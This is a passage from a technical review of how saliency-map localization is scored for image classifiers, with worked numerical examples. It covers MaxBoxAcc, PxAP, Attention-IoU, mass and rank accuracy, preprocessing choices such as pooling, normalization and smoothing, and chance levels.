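MaxBoxAcc(δ) = the maximum over τ of the share of images whose box at threshold τ has an IoU of at least δ with the true box

Choe and colleagues set δ to 0.5 and use the same τ for every image. They score only the map for the correct class, so the network's classification accuracy does not directly affect the score.

When exact masks are available, they use pixel average precision (PxAP) instead. It pools the pixels of all the images, computes precision and recall at every threshold, and sums the precision at each threshold times the increase in recall from the previous one. For a single image, this is the version of average precision that includes pixels with equal scores at the same time.

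Pooling makes PxAP depend on the scale of each map, unlike an average precision computed separately for each image. Suppose two images each have 10 signal pixels among 100. The first map assigns 1 to the signal pixels, 0.6 to half of the 90 background pixels and 0 to the rest. The second assigns 1 to one signal pixel, 0.5 to the other nine and 0 to the background. Each map has an average precision of 1 on its own, but when the pixels are pooled, the 45 background pixels at 0.6 outrank nine signal pixels from the other image, so PxAP is 0.69. PxAP suits cases where users will apply one cutoff to every image, but a per-image average is better for testing whether each map ranks its signal pixels above the background.

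### What happened to the earlier gains

Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods on three datasets, with three networks for each. They gave every method the same computing budget, tried 30 random settings for each method, and chose among those settings using the same small set of annotated images. The table gives CAM's score in percent and the other methods' differences from it in percentage points.

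| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAcc) | CUB (MaxBoxAcc) | OpenImages (PxAP) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Most of the reported progress disappeared. The best method led CAM by 0.2 points on average, and the differences went up or down depending on the network and dataset. A baseline that always highlights the centre of the image, without using a saliency map, scored 52.5% on ImageNet, only 11 points below CAM. Choe and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to thresholds, different training settings and unequal use of annotated images. Their experiment changes all of these together, so it doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed.

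Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) then replaced MaxBoxAcc with MaxBoxAccV2 in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. It averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so that a method can't rank first by suiting only one level of strictness. It also uses a box around every connected region, not just the largest, and keeps the best match. This helps with small objects but also makes it easier for maps with many scattered regions to score well. With this metric for ImageNet and average precision for the other two datasets, the overall means of all five later methods were 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM's.

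Later papers adopted these scores. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) calls them "threshold-free", although MaxBoxAcc is computed at the best threshold. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) uses MaxBoxAccV2 and PxAP so that its improvements don't depend on a chosen threshold.

*Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) argues that finding the best threshold requires the true boxes of the test images, which a weakly supervised method shouldn't have. It therefore computes the scores on a separate set of bird photographs. This objection matters less for planted signals, where the masks exist to compare the maps and nobody claims to find the objects without them.

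Even at the best threshold, the score depends on whether annotated boxes were used to select the model. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM's MaxBoxAcc on the bird photographs was about 70% when the model was selected using annotated boxes, but only 29% to 33% when it was selected using class labels.

### Attention-IoU

A soft version of IoU needs no threshold because it compares the values directly. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for studying bias in image classifiers. It is designed to compare a map with a mask or two maps with each other, such as the maps for "blond hair" and "male" on the same face. Ordinary IoU would require turning both maps into regions first.

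They first divide each map by its sum, so that M̂₁ and M̂₂ each add up to 1. The score is then

Attention-IoU = Σ M̂₁·M̂₂ / Σ ((M̂₁ + M̂₂)/2)²

where both sums run over all pixels. The numerator is large when both maps are high in the same places, and the denominator plays the role of the union. Identical maps score 1 and maps that don't overlap score 0. Multiplying a map by a constant has no effect.

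When one of the maps is a mask, the formula simplifies. If m is the mass accuracy and Q is the sum of the squared values of the normalized saliency map, then

Attention-IoU = 4m / (|G|·Q + 2m + 1).

The score rises with relevance inside the mask but falls when a few pixels hold most of the relevance, because that makes Q large. Map A has the best mass accuracy of the three small maps (0.526), but its single spike raises |G|·Q to 3.02 and lowers its score to 0.415, compared with 0.728 for map B and 0.719 for map C.

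The penalty for a partial map is milder than with ordinary IoU. A map that marks a quarter of the signal evenly and nothing else scores 0.571 instead of 0.25. A map that covers the signal and three times as much background, all at the same value, also scores 0.571. Even a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.308 in the 100-pixel example. Scores from the two kinds of IoU are therefore not comparable, even for binary maps.

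Serianni and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained 20 networks at each of several levels of correlation between bird and background, and compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with the bird's outline. As the correlation rose from 50% to 100%, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21.

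The score fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, although they write that the fall in the score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in accuracy. The two still move in the same direction, which is good evidence that the score responds when a model shifts its attention to the background. But every map came from Grad-CAM, so the experiment doesn't test whether Attention-IoU ranks different attribution methods correctly.

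## Preparing the map and the mask for scoring

Every metric so far takes a map with one value per pixel, on the same grid as the mask. Attribution methods rarely produce such a map directly. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel of a colour image three values, some of them negative, and Grad-CAM gives a small grid that has to be enlarged. The steps that convert this output to the required form can change a score as much as switching attribution methods can.

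### Pooling the colour channels

Pooling reduces the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue channels to one value. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this, so they tried ten rules on CLEVR-XAI. In the table, R_i is the relevance of channel i, and the last column gives each rule's result for a pixel whose channels have relevances of 4, 3 and −12.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
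| Positive part of the sum | max(0, Σ R_i) | 0 |
| Absolute value of the sum | abs(Σ R_i) | 5 |
| L1 norm | Σ abs(R_i) | 19 |
| Max-norm | max of abs(R_i) | 12 |
| L2 norm | √(Σ R_i²) | 13 |
| Squared L2 norm | Σ R_i² | 169 |
| L1 norm, positive values only | Σ max(0, R_i) | 7 |
| Max-norm, positive values only | max of max(0, R_i) | 4 |
| L2 norm, positive values only | √(Σ max(0, R_i)²) | 5 |
| Squared L2 norm, positive values only | Σ max(0, R_i)² | 25 |

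Depending on the rule, this pixel could be one of the most important in the image or have no relevance. The order of operations also matters, because adding the channels first gives −5, while discarding the −12 first leaves 7.

The L2 norm and its square always put pixels in the same order, so they give the same rank scores, but their mass scores can differ greatly. In the CLEVR-XAI experiments, a squared L2 norm gave the best mass accuracy, with the full version best for LRP, Excitation Backprop, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the positive-only version best for Integrated Gradients. For rank accuracy, the max-norm was best for every method that needed pooling.

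### What squaring does to mass accuracy

Maps A, B and C have only one channel, so the squared L2 norm simply squares each of their values.

| Map | Original | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/19 = 0.526 | 100/109 = 0.917 | 0.999 |
| B | 40/105 = 0.381 | 160/365 = 0.438 | 0.533 |
| C | 30/82 = 0.366 | 150/204 = 0.735 | 0.879 |

All three scores rise, and B and C swap places. To see why, let w be the average relevance of a region, weighted by the relevance itself: w = Σ R² / Σ R. If m is the mass accuracy before squaring and m′ the mass accuracy after it, then

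m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × w_inside / w_outside.

Squaring therefore raises the score whenever relevance is typically stronger inside the mask than outside it. In map C, w is 5 inside and 1.04 outside, because most of the misplaced relevance is very faint. In map B, w is 4 inside and 3.15 outside, so squaring raises the score much less.

Higher powers continue the trend until only the highest pixel matters. Mass accuracy then approaches the pointing game score, which is 1 for maps A and C and 0 for map B.

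Some of the published CLEVR-XAI scores involve a fourth power. Arras and colleagues also tried squaring the gradient before pooling, and this version gave the plain gradient its best mass accuracy, 0.49. The squared pooling rule then squared the values again, so that score is based on fourth powers of the gradient. SmoothGrad's best version also averaged squared gradients before pooling. LRP's relevance was squared only once, and Grad-CAM's maps were not squared because they have a single channel and skip the pooling step.

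The mass scores therefore compare methods at different powers, and part of any gap between methods may come from the exponent. The exponent does not fully explain Grad-CAM's poor result, because Grad-CAM also had the lowest rank accuracy (0.17), which squaring cannot affect.

### Tuning each method to the metric

For each metric, Arras and colleagues report each method's results with the settings and pooling rule that gave it the highest score. They explain that this differs from ordinary tuning in machine learning, where researchers choose settings on one set of data and report results on another.

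Choosing the best of several results makes every method look at least as good as it would with settings fixed in advance. With almost 40,000 questions, very little of this increase in score comes from luck. The larger problem is that users with ordinary photographs have no mask to tune against, so they may end up with much worse settings.

Some methods also benefit more than others because they have many more settings. SmoothGrad had four versions, five noise levels, four sample counts and ten pooling rules, for up to 800 combinations. The plain gradient had 20, and Grad-CAM had three, one for each layer tested.

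These settings greatly affected the scores. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower on mass accuracy and at least 0.08 lower on rank accuracy with settings in line with its inventors' advice, which is to use no more than 100 samples and a noise level of at least 0.10. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on mass accuracy and 0.53 on rank accuracy with a grey baseline image, but only 0.27 on both with the usual black one. The black baseline would have dropped it from third to ninth out of eleven on mass accuracy.

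The scale of the input image can affect the scores. The CLEVR-XAI images had pixel values from 0 to 1, so their grey background was well above zero. Arras and colleagues expect that shifting the values to an average of zero would have helped Gradient×Input, because multiplying the gradient by background values close to zero would have removed most of the relevance there.

In the study's favour, the researchers tuned only on the simple questions and then used the same settings for the complex ones, where the methods ranked in largely the same order. It would be fairer to fix one pooling rule for all methods, or to report each method's lowest and highest scores across all the rules.

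### Choosing what to do with negative values

How to treat negative relevance depends on what the sign means. In a plain gradient map, the sign of a pixel's value doesn't affect its importance, so taking absolute values or squares is reasonable. In Integrated Gradients and LRP, a negative value usually represents evidence against the answer, so it makes more sense to discard it or score it separately.

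Taking absolute values can reorder the pixels, while discarding negative values only creates ties at zero, but both can affect rank scores as well as mass scores.

A scoring rule that looks neutral can still suit one method. In a study covered below, Rao and colleagues scored only positive relevance, and LRP did very well. They suggest this is because their version of LRP favours positive contributions as it passes relevance back through the network.

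### Normalization

Normalization puts maps on a common scale. Dividing a map by its maximum or its sum doesn't change its mass accuracy, but min-max normalization can, because it first subtracts the lowest value. If that value is −1, the subtraction adds 1 to every pixel. Adding 1 to each pixel of the three small maps has this effect:

| Map | Original mass accuracy | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
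| A | 0.526 | 20/119 = 0.168 |
| B | 0.381 | 50/205 = 0.244 |
| C | 0.366 | 40/182 = 0.220 |

Map A falls from first to last because its score depended on its many zero pixels, and those pixels now hold most of the relevance. The rank scores don't change. One negative pixel is enough to cause this problem. If one of map A's 81 zero pixels outside the mask were −1, min-max normalization would lower its mass accuracy to 20/118 = 0.169.

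Normalization also matters when one threshold is used for many images. Suppose two maps both have a value of 1 on the object and between 0 and 0.2 elsewhere, but the second also has one background pixel at −1. Min-max normalization leaves the first map unchanged. In the second, the object stays at 1 while the rest of the background rises to between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 would then select only the object in the first map but all except one pixel in the second.

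*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* finds this problem in real maps. On photographs of birds (the CUB dataset), almost every map with a minimum below −0.07 failed to localize the bird after min-max normalization. The paper compares four rules, where F is the raw map:

- **Min-max:** (F − min F) / (max F − min F)
- **Max:** F / max F
- **PaS:** (F − min F) / (90th percentile of F − min F), which stops a few very high values from setting the scale
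- **IVR:** (F − q) / (max F − q), where q is a low or middle percentile of F, chosen on annotated validation images

IVR is the paper's own proposal. The table shows scores averaged over three networks for CAM and for Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the image during training. The scores are MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and CUB, and PxAP for OpenImages.

| Rule | CAM, ImageNet | CAM, OpenImages | CAM, CUB | Hide-and-Seek, CUB |
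|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Max | 63.5 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| PaS | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| IVR | 64.2 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

On the bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek is half a point behind CAM with min-max normalization but 3.6 points ahead with IVR. Its score varies by 9.8 points between normalization rules, while the six training methods in the study differ by at most 3.6 points when all use min-max normalization.

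Choe and colleagues used min-max normalization when they concluded that later methods barely improved on CAM. *Normalization Matters* reports that, with IVR, only Hide-and-Seek and CutMix beat CAM on the bird photographs, while the other three methods do worse. Its response to Choe and colleagues, that all of the later methods improve on CAM for these photographs, is therefore too strong.

There is also no single best rule. Max normalization did best on OpenImages, where the lowest values vary much less between images than the highest ones. Setting the classifier's negative weights to zero before computing the maps, which removes the source of very low values, changed the order again. Min-max then did slightly better than max normalization for Hide-and-Seek on the bird photographs (75.3 against 74.9), and it was the best rule on OpenImages.

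Min-max, max and IVR only shift and stretch each map, so a threshold chosen for each image can select the same regions under all three. Scores differ between them because all images share one threshold. A study avoids this problem if it uses rank scores or finds the best IoU for each image.

### Clipping extreme values

Clipping a map's highest values limits the influence of outliers. In a map of 100 pixels, clipping the top 1% lowers the highest pixel to the value of the second highest.

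| Map | Change | Mass accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 becomes 1 | 0.526 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| B | 5 becomes 4 | 0.381 | 40/104 = 0.385 |
| C | None, because six pixels tie for the top | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Map A loses most of its score because the clipped outlier was on the signal. Clipping is useful if extreme values are mostly noise, but it can remove the best evidence in a sparse map. It also creates ties: after clipping, map B has 11 pixels at its maximum, ten of them in the mask, so its pointing-game result changes from a miss to 10/11 when ties receive partial credit.

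A cutoff at the low end sets small values to zero, which helps maps with a faint background most. Setting every value of 0.5 or below to zero would put map C first on mass accuracy without changing the scores of A or B.

### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM normally attributes the model's output to the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients attributes it to the input pixels. Comparing their scores therefore compares two layers as well as two methods.

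Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separate the two effects. They put four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels, using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. They compute a map for one of the classes. The localization score is the positive relevance in that class's cell divided by the positive relevance in the whole grid. This is mass accuracy with negative values discarded and a quarter of the image as the mask, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

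They apply each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer, treating the earlier part of the network as preprocessing and explaining only what comes after it. At the input, the gradient-based methods put almost as much positive relevance outside the correct cell as inside it. At the final layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did poorly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage in this test therefore comes from the layer at which it is applied.

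Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in seven networks. They added LRP, which scored well at all three layers, although its results depended heavily on the choice of propagation rules.

The comparison is fairer at a shared layer, but explaining the final layer is easier. The map shows which positions in the final feature maps mattered, and each position may depend on a large part of the image. Someone who wants to know which pixels the model used still needs the score at the input.

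A photograph in the grid can also contain real evidence for the class in another cell, for instance when both show dogs. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, DiFull, which processes the four photographs separately and gives each its own classification head, so the other cells cannot influence that head's output. Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero. The small losses at later layers came from enlarging the maps, which spreads some relevance across the borders between cells.

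### Smoothing

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring a map can improve its score considerably. They used Gaussian kernels of width K with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the input layer, blurred with K = 257 (a standard deviation of about 64 pixels), scored better than Grad-CAM at the final layer.

The improvement depends on keeping the signs until after the blur. Suppose a row of eight pixels has relevances of 5, −3, 5, −3 inside the mask and 3, −5, 3, −5 outside it. The blur replaces each value with the average of its half of the row.

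| Processing | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discard negative values, no smoothing | 10/16 = 0.625 |
| Discard negative values, then smooth | 10/16 = 0.625 |
| Smooth, then discard negative values | 4/4 = 1 |
| Smooth, then take absolute values | 4/8 = 0.5 |

Smoothing the map before removing negative values lets nearby positive and negative values cancel, which shows that the relevance is positive on balance inside the mask and negative outside it. Removing the negative values first prevents this cancellation. This matches what Rao and colleagues saw in their blurred maps, where positive and negative relevance separated cleanly.

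The improvement also depends on the network. Blurring helped Gradient×Input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization effectively randomizes the signs of the values entering the next layer, so the sign of a contribution no longer indicates whether it is evidence for or against the class.

Blurring also made the methods' scores more alike. On VGG11, the rank correlation across images between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

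The same blur would move most of the relevance outside a small planted signal. In the grid, most of it stays inside the target, which is 224 pixels wide. But consider a perfect map that is evenly positive on a 20×20-pixel square and zero elsewhere, so its mass accuracy is 1. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels lowers that to 0.85, one of 4 pixels to 0.71, and one of 64 pixels to about 0.02. Rank accuracy falls much less under a light blur, because the brightest 400 pixels still match the square except near its corners.

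Arras and colleagues blur the heatmaps that they lay over their images, which makes the heatmaps easier to read without changing the scores. Smoothing for display is a problem only if researchers score the blurred version for some methods and the raw version for others.

### Enlarging a coarse map

The experimenter must choose how to fill in the missing pixels when enlarging a coarse map. The simplest way is to give every pixel in a coarse cell the same value. Arras et al. and Rao et al. both use bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

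The choice can raise one metric and lower another. Suppose each coarse cell covers 32×32 pixels, only one cell has any relevance, and the signal is a 20×20-pixel square at the centre of that cell.

| Enlargement | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same value throughout the cell | 0.39 | 0.39 (average over ties) |
| Bilinear interpolation | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Interpolation lowers mass accuracy because it spreads relevance into the neighbouring cells. It raises rank accuracy because the map has a peak at the centre of the cell, where the signal happens to be. If the signal were in a corner of the cell, the peak would be in the wrong place and rank accuracy would fall.

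Grad-CAM produces one value for each position in the last convolutional layer, so any finer detail in the enlarged map, including the detail of its peak, comes from interpolation. In CLEVR-XAI, that layer has 7×7 positions, so each covers a square about 18 pixels wide, larger than the average small target object.

### Resizing and widening the mask

The mask also has to match the map's size. CLEVR-XAI's images and masks start at 320×480 pixels, but the model takes 128×128 inputs. Arras and colleagues shrink the masks the same way as the images, then count every pixel above zero as part of the object. This keeps the object's blurred edge in the mask.

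Including every pixel the object touches also makes the mask too large. An object that measures 20×20 pixels after shrinking will usually straddle the pixel grid and touch 21×21 pixels, so its mask has 441 pixels instead of 400. The mask of an 8×8 object grows from 64 to 81 pixels, an increase of 27%. Keeping only pixels that the object covers by at least half would preserve the area better but would exclude some edge pixels that the model can use.

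Deliberately widening the mask, called dilation, has a similar effect. If no relevance is negative, dilation can raise mass accuracy and the pointing-game result but never lower them, because every pixel that counted before still counts. If map A's nine weak pixels bordered the signal and dilation added exactly those pixels to the mask, map A's mass accuracy would rise from 0.526 to 1.

Rank accuracy can rise or fall after dilation, because a larger mask also increases the number of pixels selected. In this example it would rise from 0.1 to 0.57. But a map that ranks the original signal perfectly and everything else at random would usually score lower, because it would rank the added mask pixels no higher on average than the background. IoU falls for the same reason when a map fits the original mask exactly.

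A margin of a pixel or two is easy to justify if the model can use the edge. The experimenter should choose it before seeing the results and apply it to every method.

### Blank maps

Grad-CAM produces a blank map when the weighted sum of its feature maps is negative everywhere. Arras and colleagues leave such maps out, which hides what is a real failure from the user's point of view.

If 20% of a method's maps are blank and the rest have an average mass accuracy of 0.30, discarding the blank maps gives an average of 0.30, while counting them as zero gives 0.24. AUROC doesn't need a special rule because a blank map scores 0.5.

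Discarding maps can also mean that methods are scored on different test cases. For Integrated Gradients, Arras and colleagues exclude cases whose numerical approximation has a relative error of 0.01 or more. If those cases are harder than average, excluding them raises the method's score. Researchers can avoid this by comparing all methods only on images for which every method produced a valid map, and reporting how many maps each method failed to produce.

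If an almost blank map contains only rounding errors, dividing it by its maximum scales the largest error up to 1. A threshold shared by all images will then select regions of noise.

### An example with brain scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) combined several of these steps in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, a study of about 45,000 brain scans. They left the images unaltered and changed the number the model had to predict. The volume of the caudate nucleus, for example, is correlated with brain size and age, so a model could estimate it from other parts of the brain. They used measurements from elsewhere in the brain to remove these shared influences. The remaining variation should depend only on the caudate, so they used its outline in a standard brain atlas as the mask.

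They aligned every scan to the standard brain at 1 mm resolution and scored the maps by mass accuracy. They used absolute values, which is sensible when a model predicts a quantity, because evidence for a smaller caudate is just as relevant as evidence for a larger one. But taking absolute values before smoothing prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling.

Siegel and colleagues think SmoothGrad, their best-performing method, needs smoothing and a cutoff because its gradients are noisy. A cutoff also removes the faint background that lowers mass accuracy. So they tested how sensitive the results were to the cutoff and published scores at the best-performing cutoffs. This makes it harder to attribute SmoothGrad's success to a cutoff that happened to suit it.

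The masks are less certain. To confirm that the signal was local, the researchers widened the target region by 20 mm on every side, blanked it out, and found that the model could no longer predict the number. For a cube 10 mm wide, this widening increases the blanked volume from 1 to 125 cubic centimetres. The test shows that the information lies in or near the target region, but it does not establish whether relevance a few millimetres outside the atlas outline is a mistake.

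The alignment to the standard brain was also linear, so one atlas outline cannot fit every brain exactly. Dilating the mask slightly would allow for this, but even a 2 mm margin multiplies the volume of the 10 mm cube by 2.7 and more than doubles the thickness of a 3 mm sheet of cortex. Mass scores would then rise much more for thin regions than for large, compact ones.

### One formula, different settings

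Several studies use mass accuracy or a close relative of it, but they prepare the map and the mask in different ways.

| Study | Negative relevance | Region that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Discarded or squared, depending on the method | Object, including partly covered pixels |
| Clark and colleagues | Made positive | Planted shape, including its blurred edge |
| Rao and colleagues (grids) | Discarded | A quarter of the image |
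| Siegel and colleagues | Made positive | Brain region or lesion |
| Cedro and Chlebus (2026) | Scored separately | Object mask |

A score of 0.6 means something different in each row, so these scores are not comparable between studies. Software can hide the same problem within a single study. Libraries such as Quantus let the user choose some of these steps, so a paper needs to state the settings and the order of the steps as well as the metric and the library.

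### Which steps can change which scores

In the table, "ties" means that a step can change the score only by making different values equal. AUROC, average precision, and IoU at the best threshold for each image behave like rank accuracy. The earth mover's distance behaves like mass accuracy, except that a wider mask can also make it worse. The mass column assumes the map has no negative values, except in the two rows that deal with them.

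| Step | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU at a fraction of each map's maximum | IoU at one fixed value for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a pooling rule | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Take absolute values | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Set negative values to zero | No change if any value is positive | Can change | Ties | No change if any value is positive | No change if the threshold is positive |
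| Divide by the map's maximum or sum | No change | No change | No change | No change | Can change |
| Subtract the minimum | No change | Can change | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Square non-negative values | No change | Can change | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Clip the highest values | Ties | Can change | Ties | Can change | Changes only if the threshold is above the clipping level |
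| Smooth or enlarge the map | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Widen the mask | Can only rise | Can only rise | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

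## Mask size and chance levels

Widening a mask can raise the score of an unchanged map, partly because a larger mask contains more relevance by chance. Judging a score therefore requires knowing its chance level, the average score of a map that carries no information about the mask. A rank accuracy of 0.3 is a clear success if the mask covers 1% of the image, but no better than chance if it covers 30%.

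### What a random map scores

One way to make an uninformative map is to take any saliency map without negative values and shuffle its pixels. Every relevance value is then equally likely to land anywhere in the image, and most chance levels follow directly from the area fraction p:

- **Pointing game:** The highest pixel lands in the mask with probability |G|/N = p.
- **Mass accuracy:** Each pixel's expected relevance is the map's mean, so the mask holds on average |G| times the mean out of a total of N times the mean. The ratio is p.
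- **Rank accuracy:** The top |G| pixels are a random sample of the image, and a fraction p of them lies in the mask on average.
- **AUROC:** A mask pixel is as likely to rank above an outside pixel as below it, so the score is 0.5 for any mask.
- **IoU:** A random region that covers a fraction q of the image shares about pqN pixels with the mask, and the two together cover about (p + q − pq)N. The score is about pq/(p + q − pq).

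Average precision is slightly above p, because a lucky hit at the very top of the ranking has a precision of 1. For a random ranking without ties, the exact average is

p + (1 − p)(H − 1)/(N − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

In the 100-pixel example this gives 0.138 instead of 0.1. In a 224×224 image the difference is only about 0.0002.

| Score of a random map | p = 1.4% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
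|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, mass accuracy, rank accuracy | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average precision (224×224 image) | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| IoU, region the size of the mask | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.176 |
| IoU, half of the image | 0.014 | 0.091 | 0.231 |
| IoU, the whole image | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

The chance level of IoU rises with the size of the selected region. Selecting every pixel gives an IoU of p, so a score computed at the best threshold for each image cannot fall below p, however bad the map is.

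### Coarse maps and small masks

Small masks also lower the highest score that a coarse map can reach. A 7×7 Grad-CAM map for a 224×224 image has cells of 32×32 = 1,024 pixels. A 709-pixel mask fills at most 709/1,024 = 69% of one cell. Before interpolation, every pixel in a cell has the same value, so even a map with all its relevance in the correct cell has a mass accuracy of at most 0.69. Its rank accuracy has the same limit if the score averages over ties.

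A mask rarely fits inside one cell. If it is a square of about 27×27 pixels at a random position, the fullest cell is on average 43% full. In the worst case, the square is centered on the corner where four cells meet and fills 17% of each. Bilinear interpolation also lowers the maximum mass accuracy, from 0.69 to 0.43 for a square centered in a cell, although it can raise rank accuracy.

Coarse maps also give much more variable results by chance. Suppose the mask lies inside one cell and a map puts all its relevance in one of the 49 cells, chosen at random. The average mass accuracy is 0.69/49 = 0.014, the same as for shuffled pixels. But the map scores 0.69 once in 49 tries on average and 0 otherwise, so a handful of images gives very little evidence of whether a coarse method beats chance.

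A Grad-CAM cell covers about 334 pixels in CLEVR-XAI, so mass accuracy before interpolation is at most 0.57 for a small target of average size (189 pixels) and 0.12 for the smallest target (40 pixels).

### Large targets in CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues repeated their scoring on simple questions whose target object has at least 1,000 pixels. They count pixels at the model's input size of 128×128, so these targets cover at least 6.1% of the image, compared with 2.6% for the average target. (At the original size of 320×480, 1,000 pixels would be only 0.65% of the image, and the filter would keep most small objects. They say that it removes them.)

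The table gives the scores for all correctly answered questions and for those with large targets. The middle column, explained below, is an estimate of how much the larger mask alone would raise mass accuracy.

| Method | Mass, all | Mass, large | Mass, estimate from size | Rank, all | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
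| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
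| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

(VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Deconvnet is similar to Guided Backprop but ignores which ReLU units were active.)

The order of the methods changes considerably on large targets. On mass accuracy, Gradient is 0.09 behind Guided Backprop over all targets but 0.06 ahead on large ones. It rises from eighth to fourth, also overtaking Integrated Gradients, while Guided Backprop falls to ninth. On rank accuracy, Grad-CAM rises from last place to a tie with Gradient. LRP ranks first on both metrics for both sets of questions, though Excitation Backprop ties with it on rank accuracy for large targets.

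A higher chance level explains only a small part of the 0.33 rise in Gradient's mass accuracy. No target has more than 2,040 pixels, so chance is at most 0.125, about 0.10 higher than for the average target.

Most of the increase in mass accuracy probably comes from the ratio between signal and background. Let d be the contrast of a map, meaning its average relevance inside the mask divided by its average relevance outside. Then the mass accuracy m is

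m = dp / (dp + 1 − p), or equivalently m/(1 − m) = d · p/(1 − p).

If the contrast stays the same while the mask grows, mass accuracy rises because the signal has more pixels and the background has fewer. The estimates in the table are for a target that grows from 428 to 1,000 pixels while each method keeps the same contrast. They are rough because they apply the formula to averages and most targets in the subset have more than 1,000 pixels. Still, the estimate for Guided Backprop is 0.77, and its actual score was 0.76. Gradient and Grad-CAM improved by more than estimated, so something else must also have raised their scores.

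One possible explanation is that the questions were easier. Removing small masks also removes large objects that are partly hidden. Arras and colleagues intended this because they were studying question difficulty. The cutoff is high even for large objects, whose masks average 679 pixels with a standard deviation of 286. The remaining targets are therefore mostly close to the camera and in full view, and the model may have concentrated on them more.

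Their test of confident answers suggests that difficulty matters less than size. On those answers, Gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.51 and Grad-CAM's rank accuracy from 0.17 to 0.19. These changes are small compared with the effect of large targets, but confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A cleaner experiment would render the same unobstructed object at several sizes and score the maps for each.

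The nested masks for complex questions avoid the problem more directly, because the maps stay the same while the mask grows. The table shows rank accuracy on correctly answered questions that don't involve counting. The chance levels come from the average mask sizes over all complex questions, so they are approximate.

| | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
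| Chance | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

VarGrad's score hardly changes on the broader masks, but its ratio to chance falls from about six to about two. Deconvnet scores higher on these masks, but its lead over chance shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. Only LRP's score rises by more than the chance level does.

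### Three datasets with very different masks

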